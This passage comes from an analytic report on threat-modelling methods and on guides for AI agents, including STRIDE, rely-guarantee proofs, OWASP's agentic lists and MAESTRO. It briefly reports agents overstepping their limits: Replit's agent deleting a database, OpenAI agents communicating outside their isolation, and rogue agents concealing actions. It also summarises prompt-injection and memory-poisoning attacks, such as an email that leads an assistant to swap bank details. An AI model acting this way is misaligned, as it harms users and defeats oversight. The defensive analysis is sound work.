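- Information disclosure: revealing data to someone who shouldn't have it
- Denial of service: making a system unusable
- Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one shouldn't have

A team draws a diagram of the system, marks the trust boundaries, and considers which of the six threat types could affect each part. At the accounting firm, "spoofing" would lead someone to ask whether a stranger could log in as the clerk. The team might correctly answer that the password check prevents this, and never consider an agent that logs in as the clerk with the clerk's permission. "Repudiation" is more promising, because it leads the team to ask whether they could prove from the log who deleted a file. But the checklist doesn't include the question of whether each account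 still belongs to just one person.

*Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2014) describes a method that deals directly with assumptions. A team at Microsoft developed it for products that exchange data. Before the teams behind two products meet, each writes down what it expects the other to check, what it promises about the data it sends, and which uses it doesn't support. An attacker may be able to exploit any disagreement. For instance, the makers of a mail server may expect the reader to judge whether a message is genuine, while the makers of an email agent expect the server to have removed anything dangerous. Shostack called the method experimental because there was little advice on how to make it work.

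### How much STRIDE finds

STRIDE is unusual among these methods because researchers have measured its results. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, had 57 master's students in computer science use it in teams on the same system. The researchers then compared the teams' threats with a reference list. They calculated

precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported,

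recall = correct threats reported ÷ all threats on the reference list.

Average precision was 81% and average recall was 36%. If the list had 100 threats, a typical team would find 36 of them, miss 64, and report about 8 incorrect ones. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour of work.

Most of what the students reported was correct, so a security team can take STRIDE's results seriously. But a short list of results is poor evidence that a system is safe. Professionals who know their own system might find more threats than the students did, but they also share its designers' assumptions. Recall was measured against a reference list, so a threat that both the researchers and the students overlooked didn't lower anyone's score.

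Newer studies use language models for threat modeling. *ACSE-Eval* (2025) tested several on 100 realistic Amazon cloud systems. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were best at identifying threats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the most sophisticated threat models but had trouble categorizing threats correctly. Current models are much stronger and would probably score higher. However, this kind of test scores models on matching threats that were already documented, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can find an assumption everyone else had missed.

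### Trust assumptions in requirements

Charles Haley, Robin Laney, Jonathan Moffett and Bashar Nuseibeh developed a way to find assumptions before anyone designs the software. In *Security Requirements Engineering* (2008), they ask the analyst to argue that a system will meet each security requirement, and to keep asking what supports each step of the argument. Eventually the analyst reaches a claim that has no support and has to be accepted, which they call a trust assumption.

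One of their examples is close to the accounting firm's case. A company wants only its human resources staff to see personnel records. The system will show a record to anyone with valid credentials, so the analyst has to argue that only those staff have them. That is true if administrators hand out credentials in person and are honest and reliable. The analyst then looks for exceptions, such as a dishonest staff member, an outsider who tricks someone into revealing a password, or a person who keeps the credentials after moving to another department.

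The analyst can then add a safeguard for an exception or accept the risk, and either decision is recorded. This written record is where the method helps most with AI agents. In 2008, an analyst would have had no reason to list as an exception a clerk lending credentials to a program that reads email from strangers. But the argument would have included the claim that whoever presents the credentials belongs to the department, and someone rereading it after buying an agent could see that the claim was no longer true.

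### What a protocol needs from its surroundings

Mathematical proof can expose assumptions that an informal argument would leave out. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Cliff Jones devised rely-guarantee reasoning for programs that run at the same time and can interfere with each other. An ordinary specification lists what must be true before a program runs and what will be true afterwards. Jones added two conditions. The rely condition defines how much outside interference the program can tolerate, and the guarantee condition limits how much the program will interfere with others.

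*Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols* (Yatapanage and Jones, 2024) applies rely/guarantee reasoning to the Needham–Schroeder protocol, in which Alice and Bob exchange secret random numbers to establish who they are. The first difficulty was that neither the original 1978 paper nor Lowe's later one stated the protocol's overall goal. Yatapanage and Jones tried an ambitious goal: when the protocol finishes, Alice and Bob have each identified the other, and nobody else knows both numbers.

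To prove this, they needed four assumptions about everyone on the network:

- Every random number is new.
- Only the intended recipient can read a message.
- Nobody leaks. Anyone who receives a secret from Alice may send it back to Alice but to no one else.
- Nobody forges. Anyone who puts a name in a message uses their own.

Charlie, the dishonest user in Lowe's attack, breaks the last two by sending Alice's number to Bob under Alice's name. The rule against leaking is especially dangerous to rely on because no participant can check it without knowing who really sent each message, which is what the protocol is supposed to establish.

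According to the study, Lowe's repair doesn't guarantee the ambitious goal, since a dishonest recipient can always pass a secret on. Yatapanage and Jones therefore wrote a second, weaker specification that requires only Alice to be honest. If Charlie passes Alice's number to an honest Bob, who then believes he is talking to Alice, her side of the protocol must not finish. The repaired protocol meets this specification even though Charlie has lied about who he is.

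Yatapanage and Jones list other assumptions that protocols commonly rely on, including that it isn't economic for an attacker to try every possible key. This depends on the attacker's costs, and it belongs in the same document as the mathematics because someone has to revisit it when computing gets cheaper.

The study began with an attack that had been famous for almost thirty years, so it can't show that the method would have found the attack in 1978. Yatapanage and Jones wrote their proofs by hand for a three-message protocol and left software support to future work. A similar analysis of an AI agent would be far harder, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a language model will do.

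### When to look again

A list of assumptions starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. The easiest remedy is to review it on a fixed schedule. Dewar and colleagues recommend repeating all five steps in every planning cycle, partly because each round tends to find assumptions that earlier ones missed. But if a firm reviews its list once a year and an assumption fails at a random time, the firm will keep relying on it for six months on average. That delay may be acceptable for army doctrine, but it is too long when attackers exploit software flaws within days.

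Named triggers can prompt a review sooner. The firm could agree to review its list whenever it buys software that can act on its own, or whenever a signpost appears. Chromium's engineers rewrote their threat model after Spectre, but a disclosure that alarming would have prompted a review anyway. Triggers are more valuable for gradual changes. The UK AI Security Institute was slow to revisit its judgement about Internet access as models improved, and might have done so sooner under a rule requiring a review for each new model. Somebody still has to choose the triggers, and a change that nobody foresaw won't set one off.

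A third approach is continuous testing, in which an organisation's own AI agents keep trying to break its security guarantees. OpenAI, which recommended this in its August 2026 technical report, argued that several harmless-looking changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap, and it expects the testing to improve as models do. Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, calls the guarantees "security invariants" and defines them as "the security properties we believe to be true", which makes them assumptions that a machine can test.

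If the accounting firm had an agent try to open the payroll from the invoice account every hour, the firm would learn about a mistaken permission the same day instead of at the next annual review. The agent could also look for new routes to the payroll file, which the firm's monthly test in the first section doesn't do because it repeats the same few requests.

OpenAI hasn't published results that show how well this works. Brockman, its president, writes that the company already tests its invariants continuously. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said more cautiously that the company was "investing in automation" to test the boundaries of its research environments in this way. Brockman's one example is his personal website, where an OpenAI model found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, including a setting that let other people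 forge emails from him, and then fixed them in an hour. He thought many of the 13 probably couldn't be exploited on their own. This was a single check of a simple site, there was no count of what the model missed, and Brockman's company sells such models.

Continuous testing also covers fewer assumptions than the other two approaches. An agent can test whether the invoice account can open the payroll, but not whether the clerk is afraid of prison, whether a manager reads what he approves, or whether outsiders still find it too tedious to study the firm's suppliers. People have to review those assumptions, either on a set date or after a triggering event. Using an agent for testing adds the new assumption that it will stay inside the firm's systems when told to attack them.

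### What isn't on the list

All these methods produce lists that include only what someone thought to write down. Dewar and colleagues admit that planners can't know when they have found every assumption. OpenAI's proposal has the same limit, because an organisation has to state a guarantee before its agents can try to break it. Constantly testing whether OpenAI's sandboxes could reach the Internet might have exposed the flaws in its package service, but it wouldn't have revealed the agents' message board unless someone had also thought to test whether separate sandboxes could communicate.

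Outsiders may question what insiders take for granted, and two teams that compare their assumptions can discover that each was relying on the other. Rely-guarantee reasoning helps most, because a proof fails if it lacks an assumption it needs, and the point of failure shows the analyst where to look. But this works only for what the mathematical model includes, and Yatapanage and Jones point out that any such model leaves something out, such as attacks that learn a secret from how long a computer takes to answer. For example, a proof about a payroll system that models each account as having one user would succeed without covering the clerk's agent.

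## Threat-modelling guides written for AI agents

General threat-modelling methods leave a team to work out for itself how an AI agent might fail. Since early 2025, several organisations have published guides that list agent-specific threats as a starting point. These lists help with failures that people have already noticed, but most include little about the assumptions built into the systems around the agent.

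### OWASP's lists

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced the best-known list in December 2025. It has ten risks:

- Goal hijack: hostile text redirects the agent.
- Tool misuse: the agent uses a legitimate tool destructively.
- Identity and privilege abuse: the agent acts beyond its intended rights, for example with leaked credentials.
- Supply chain vulnerabilities: somebody tampers with a component the agent loads.
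- Unexpected code execution: ordinary language leads the agent to run dangerous code.
- Memory and context poisoning: false information in the agent's memory changes what it does later.
- Insecure communication: forged messages mislead other agents.
- Cascading failures: one wrong signal spreads through a series of automated steps.
- Exploitation of human trust: a confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action.
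- Rogue agents: an agent conceals what it is doing or acts on its own initiative.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these risks are not theoretical, but they name an incident for only six of them. They use EchoLeak to illustrate the first and Replit's deleted database to illustrate the last. OWASP still listed this edition as current at the start of December 2026.

A team can check which of the ten risks apply to its agent. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) gives more detail, describing 17 threats and sorting them with simple questions. The team looks at threats such as manipulated goals and untraceable actions if the agent decides its own steps, and at memory poisoning if the agent relies on stored memory.

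In one of the document's examples, which would fit the accounting firm, an email causes an AI office assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and an employee who trusts the assistant sends the money. In another, an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered false expense claims until the agent that processes them learns to treat them as normal.

OWASP defines misaligned and deceptive behaviour, one of the 17 threats, as something that can happen without an attacker, but an attacker causes it in both the office-assistant and expense-claim examples. The scenarios vary in quality. One involves a military drone that reportedly treated its operator's abort command as an obstacle, but the US Air Force officer who told the story later said it was a thought experiment.

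OWASP (2025) says the Top 10 had more than 100 contributors. Contributors to the longer document include employees of CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zenity, which all sell security products. Its reviewers include people from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP says its sponsors have no special influence.

### MAESTRO and two additions to STRIDE

Huang (2025) proposed a method called MAESTRO in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a blog post for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Huang considered STRIDE a good starting point, but thought it dealt poorly with agents that make unpredictable decisions, pursue the wrong goal or collude. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, its data, the software framework that runs the agent, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the users and other agents around the system. A team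 looks for threats in each layer, then for attacks that cross layers.

A later playbook turns this into a process with ten phases and also offers a 30-minute version. According to MAESTRO's *Overview*, the method is probably excessive for a single request to a model that has no tools, memory or autonomy. To decide what to fix first, users of the MAESTRO process rank each defence by

priority = (severity × likelihood × implementation gap) ÷ cost.

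A cheap defence that is missing against a severe and likely threat therefore comes first. All four inputs are the team's own judgements.

The MAESTRO playbook can also run inside Claude Code, which then interviews the team and drafts the threat model. The playbook warns people to use only the official copy, because other copies could contain altered instructions for the agent. It also requires a qualified person to review any AI-written threat model.

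The playbook uses the first edition of OWASP's threat list, which had 15 threats, and numbers its own additions from T16. OWASP has since added its own T16 and T17, so two teams could use the same number for different threats. The playbook is based on OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which still has no second version.

The two additions to STRIDE come from a separate post on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog, *Agentic AI Security* (Novack, 2025). They are "lack of accountability", when nobody clearly owns an action, and "misunderstanding", when a model misjudges a situation because it lacks context or someone has interfered. Novack calls the extended version STRIDE+LM, which is easy to confuse with STRIDE-LM, an older variant in which LM stands for lateral movement. Novack works for Aiceberg, which sells tools for explaining and monitoring AI.

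### Catalogues and official guidance

ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. A team looks up the techniques that could work against its system and checks whether it has a defence against each. ATLAS contains 84 techniques, according to *AI/Agentic Threat Modeling* (Hingel, 2026), a guide from the coding-tool company Augment Code.

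The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief describes defences for four parts of an agent: the model, the controls around it, the software that manages its memory and tools, and the tools themselves. It also divides responsibility among developers, deployers, toolmakers, users and outside parties such as online shops, so a company can see which defences are its own job. The brief does not cover criminals who use agents to attack others, but the Forum says much of its advice may also help when an agent misunderstands a harmless request. The Forum's members develop and sell the models that agents use.

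Several government documents help with parts of the problem, but none is a full method for modelling threats to agents. The Forum considers NIST's general security standards still relevant to the computers and networks that agents run on, though one of them, the Cybersecurity Framework, first appeared in 2014. NIST also published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for AI systems of all kinds. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency issued advice on the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has concentrated on prompt injection.

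### How the guides compare

| Guide | Starts from | Harm without an attacker | Older systems the agent touches | Recording and revisiting assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's lists | Attacks and failures | Partly | Mostly left to OWASP's other guides | Left to whichever method the team chooses |
| MAESTRO playbook | Components | Yes | Yes, where the agent connects to them | Both, with a form for each assumption |
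| Novack's additions to STRIDE | Types of threat | Yes | Only through STRIDE's original categories | Neither |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks | No | Mostly left to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary systems | Neither |
| Frontier Model Forum's brief | Components | Yes, briefly | Some, such as login standards and shops' websites | Calls for reassessment, but not for a list |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The system's purpose and setting | Yes | Partly | Both, for AI systems in general |

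None of these guides starts with the assumptions of systems that predate the agent. The Forum comes close when it says that common login standards assume "predictable application behavior and a single authenticated principal", but it lists this as an open problem rather than something for readers to check in their own systems.

The guides are also written mainly for people who build or deploy agents. A university that accepts essays or a supplier that runs an ordinary website may have no agent of its own and no reason to read them, even though other people's agents have changed who uses its systems.

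The playbook covers assumptions most thoroughly. MAESTRO's *Templates* has a form for each assumption, with spaces for the reason behind it, the consequences if it is wrong, a way to check it and its current status. The accounting firm, for example, could write that only the payroll clerk uses the clerk's account. Once the clerk lent the login to an agent, the firm would change the status to "invalidated". When an assumption proves false, the team has to analyse the affected threats again. A separate form for each remaining risk has a review schedule and a list of events that should prompt an earlier review, such as a new agent capability.

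Apache Magpie (2026), an open-source project, labels the statements in its threat model to show which ones a maintainer has confirmed and which are still assumptions. It kept its earlier STRIDE analysis as an appendix when it wrote the new model.

### A customer-support agent from start to finish

MAESTRO's *Worked Example* applies the ten phases to an imaginary software company. The company's agent answers customers' questions by looking up help documents and old support tickets, and can create and update tickets in the customer database.

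1. The team describes the business and records three assumptions. The company uses a model that an outside provider runs, so nobody at the company can alter it. There is only one agent, so agents can't conspire. Support staff can review the agent's answers but can't change the agent.
2. The team assigns each component to one of the seven layers.
3. It lists six possible attackers and gives the highest priority to malicious customers and outside attackers.
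4. It marks the trust boundaries. The riskiest path runs from the customer to the model, because the customer's text reaches the model alongside the company's own instructions.
5. It traces valuable data, such as customers' names and the passwords that connect the agent to other services.
6. It identifies 18 threats: 15 within single layers and three that cross layers. In one of the three, a customer's message tricks the agent into fetching another customer's record and showing it in the chat.
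7. It chooses defences. For that attack, it filters incoming text, restricts the agent's tools and limits database searches to the current customer's records.
8. It would now check whether the code contains these defences, but an imaginary company has no code.
9. It records what remains. Prompt injection and invented answers are still high risks, because no filter catches every attack and models sometimes make things up.
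10. It puts the work in order, starting with keeping each client company's data separate.

The example shows why it helps to look at the whole system. The limit on database searches, an ordinary access rule, would protect other customers' records even if the filter failed and the model followed the attacker's instructions.

The example also shows that a team can easily follow all ten phases and still miss something. The playbook's templates tell users always to include a compromised agent among the possible attackers, but the example's list of six leaves it out. The example does count invented answers as a threat, but every threat in which the agent misuses the customer database involves an attacker. It therefore omits the case where an agent merges or alters records while trying to be helpful.

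The team also never revisits its three assumptions. The second would become doubtful as soon as a customer sent an AI agent to the support chat, and the company might not notice. One proposed defence requires a person to approve every new ticket, although the team has already identified overworked reviewers as a threat.

### Do agents need new threat models?

Some security writers think the existing rules are enough. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Hale (2026), in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, recommends giving agents their own identities and controls and making someone accountable for them. IT Security Summit's *Agentic AI Security* (2026) argues for least privilege and several layers of defence.

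The best argument for this view is that an agent can do damage only through ordinary permissions and connections. If the accounting firm's invoice agent can't open the payroll, it makes no difference whether a stranger tricked it, it misunderstood the clerk or it copied another agent's bad habit. Several of the worst incidents fit this account. Replit's agent had permission to delete the database, and OpenAI's agents shared a credential for a service that could reach the Internet. Novack's figures also give it some support, since 18 of 25 threats on OWASP's lists fit STRIDE's original categories. But the figures don't measure how much harm each threat does, and Novack lists prompt injection among the threats that need new defences.

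Other writers think agents have broken a more basic assumption. TechRadar's *Why cybersecurity must evolve for the age of AI agents*, an August 2026 opinion piece by Vishal Salvi, says that security assumed systems follow defined rules. *Proofpoint on Why AI Security Must Focus on Intent* (Underhill, 2026) reports the security company Proofpoint's view that defenders have to consider what an agent is trying to do as well as what it can reach.

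The guides' best argument is that permissions can't separate a wanted payment from an unwanted one when the agent is allowed to make both. The same problem limits signed delegation. Coordination between agents causes a similar problem. Suppose one agent can read the payroll and another can send email, but neither can do both. Each has only the rights its job needs, yet the payroll can still leave the firm if the two can exchange messages.

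OpenAI should have isolated the two agents, as the old rules require, but that depends on someone knowing every way they could communicate. OpenAI's staff didn't expect the agents to exchange messages through a service that supplied software packages.

Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* recommends using both STRIDE and MAESTRO, and uses a flight-booking agent as its example. If the agent only looks up approved airlines and travellers' details, the threats are almost the same as for an ordinary program, and STRIDE works well. Once it can also contact airlines and use the company's approval system, it no longer has one fixed role. It might book the right route in the wrong year because the later flight is cheaper. Bishop Fox also says some organisations now start by treating their own agents as possible insider threats.

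The two sides recommend many of the same defences. Novack, who wants new categories, still tells companies to get the most out of their existing controls first. The two sides disagree about how much risk those defences leave, which depends on the agent's job. Least privilege may be enough for an agent that only summarises newsletters, but not for one that pays invoices. The Forum also lists how to grant and withdraw rights during a task as an open research question.

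They also mean different things by "a new threat model". Giving an agent its own account is an old defence, but a firm will do this only once it recognises agents as a separate type of actor. So the accounting firm may need to rewrite its threat model even if it keeps its access lists.

People on both sides have commercial interests, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits. Proofpoint and Aiceberg sell security products, Bishop Fox sells security services, and Huang runs a technology company. The IT Security Summit is a commercial conference, and companies that sell login and access systems benefit when customers believe older controls are enough.

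### Whether the guides find more problems

There seems to be no controlled evidence that using these guides helps people find more problems. Schneider, in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, says that reviews based on STRIDE usually find familiar threats but miss attacks that unfold over several steps. Schneider bases this on experience reviewing agentic systems as a consultant, without a measured comparison. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* reports what TITO, an automated tool, found in the code of working agents. The author helped build the tool, and a list of its findings can't show whether another method would have missed them.

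Agreement between the guides is weak evidence too, because they share authors and material. Huang helped write OWASP's longer document, the MAESTRO playbook is based on OWASP's work, and Novack sorted OWASP's threats.

The earlier study of 57 students using STRIDE shows that researchers can measure this. They could give teams the same agent system, have some use STRIDE and others MAESTRO, and compare the results. They would need a reference list of threats that didn't come from OWASP, because teams using OWASP's guide could otherwise do well by copying it.
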